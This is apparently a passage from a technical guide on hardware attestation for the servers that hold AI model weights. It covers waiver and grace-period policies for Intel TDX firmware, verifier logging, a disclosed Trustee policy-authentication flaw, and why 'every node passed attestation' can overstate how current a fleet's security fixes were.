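The key service should accept only the exact version named in the waiver, because if the waiver accepts anything "older than 1.5.24", the host could downgrade further after approval. Intel's sample code shows that policies can compare dates with the current time, so waivers can expire automatically. Trustee uses the same policy language, so one rule can cover most of the table if the attestation result includes the chip's identity and module version.

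When a waiver expires, the node still has its keys, so the operator has to remove the node, and also replace those keys if there is any sign of intrusion. At 8.6 ordinary restarts a day, a 24-hour waiver would normally give the operator several chances to swap the node without an extra stop.

Some failures shouldn't be waived. These include evidence that fails its cryptographic check, for which the draft by Voit and colleagues reserves the value 99, and hardware that the verifier doesn't recognise. In either case, the node could be anything. A waiver is also meaningless if a flaw lets a node misreport its version, as AMD's microcode flaw does, because the approver can't know what they are accepting. If the verifier malfunctions, the right response is to try again or use another verifier.

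The verifier's output should show which rule admitted the node so that the log can record it. Intel Trust Authority lists matched and unmatched policies in its results, but only when the customer has supplied its own policy. With those lists, a log could show that a node failed the normal policy and passed the waiver policy. IETF's *EAR* (2025), an earlier version of the results format, has an optional field for the policy's identifier. Storing the original evidence as well lets the operator judge the node again if someone later finds a fault in the verifier.

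None of this helps if an intruder can rewrite the policy. According to Kodem's *CVE-2025-61779*, versions of Trustee before 0.15.0 didn't check whether a client was authenticated when it submitted an attestation policy. Anyone who could reach that interface might have loosened the rules for the whole fleet without approval. An operator should record policy changes in a log that the key service's own administrators can't edit.

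### "Every node passed" and "every node was current"

After a run, a developer may want to tell customers, insurers or a regulator that the weights stayed on attested machines. "Every node passed the policy" means the verifier accepted each node under rules the operator chose, while "every node was current" means each node had the newest security fixes on a stated date. A fleet with grace periods or waivers can meet the first claim and fall far short of the second.

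In the example fleet of 4 December 2026, only 700 of the 2,000 nodes run the TDX module that TCB-R 21 requires. Suppose the policy requires UpToDate status under Intel's standard collateral and gives the 200 nodes with the oldest firmware a grace period. The counts are for the case where Intel has published no newer recovery by then.

| Statement | Nodes for which it is true |
|---|---|
| The node passed the operator's policy | 2,000 |
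| The node was UpToDate under the standard collateral | 1,800 |
| The node was UpToDate under the early collateral | 700 |
| The node's TDX module had no flaw that Intel had disclosed | 0 |

The last row is zero because the flaws Intel disclosed in August 2026 affect module 1.5.28 and earlier. All four rows describe the same machines on the same day and cover only Intel's components.

A statement that every node "passed attestation" can be weaker still. Trust Authority's built-in default policy checks that the components that produce the evidence are up to date, which Intel cautions isn't the same as judging the machine's TCB status. A developer that used only that policy could truthfully report 2,000 successful attestations without having set any minimum for the firmware that protects the guests.

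The claim also needs a stated time period. Secret Network's vulnerable nodes had all passed their checks when they joined. A record of checks from the first day of a training run can't support a claim about the next 89 days. Machines also fail during the run and spares replace them, so more than 2,000 servers may hold keys at some point, and "every node" has to include those that left.

An accurate statement for the example fleet would give the dates, policy version and collateral edition, and say that 200 nodes ran under a grace period. It would also give the number of waivers, the longest time any node spent under one, and the parts that the verifier didn't check. An outside reader could check these details against the logs, whereas "fully attested" is too vague to check.
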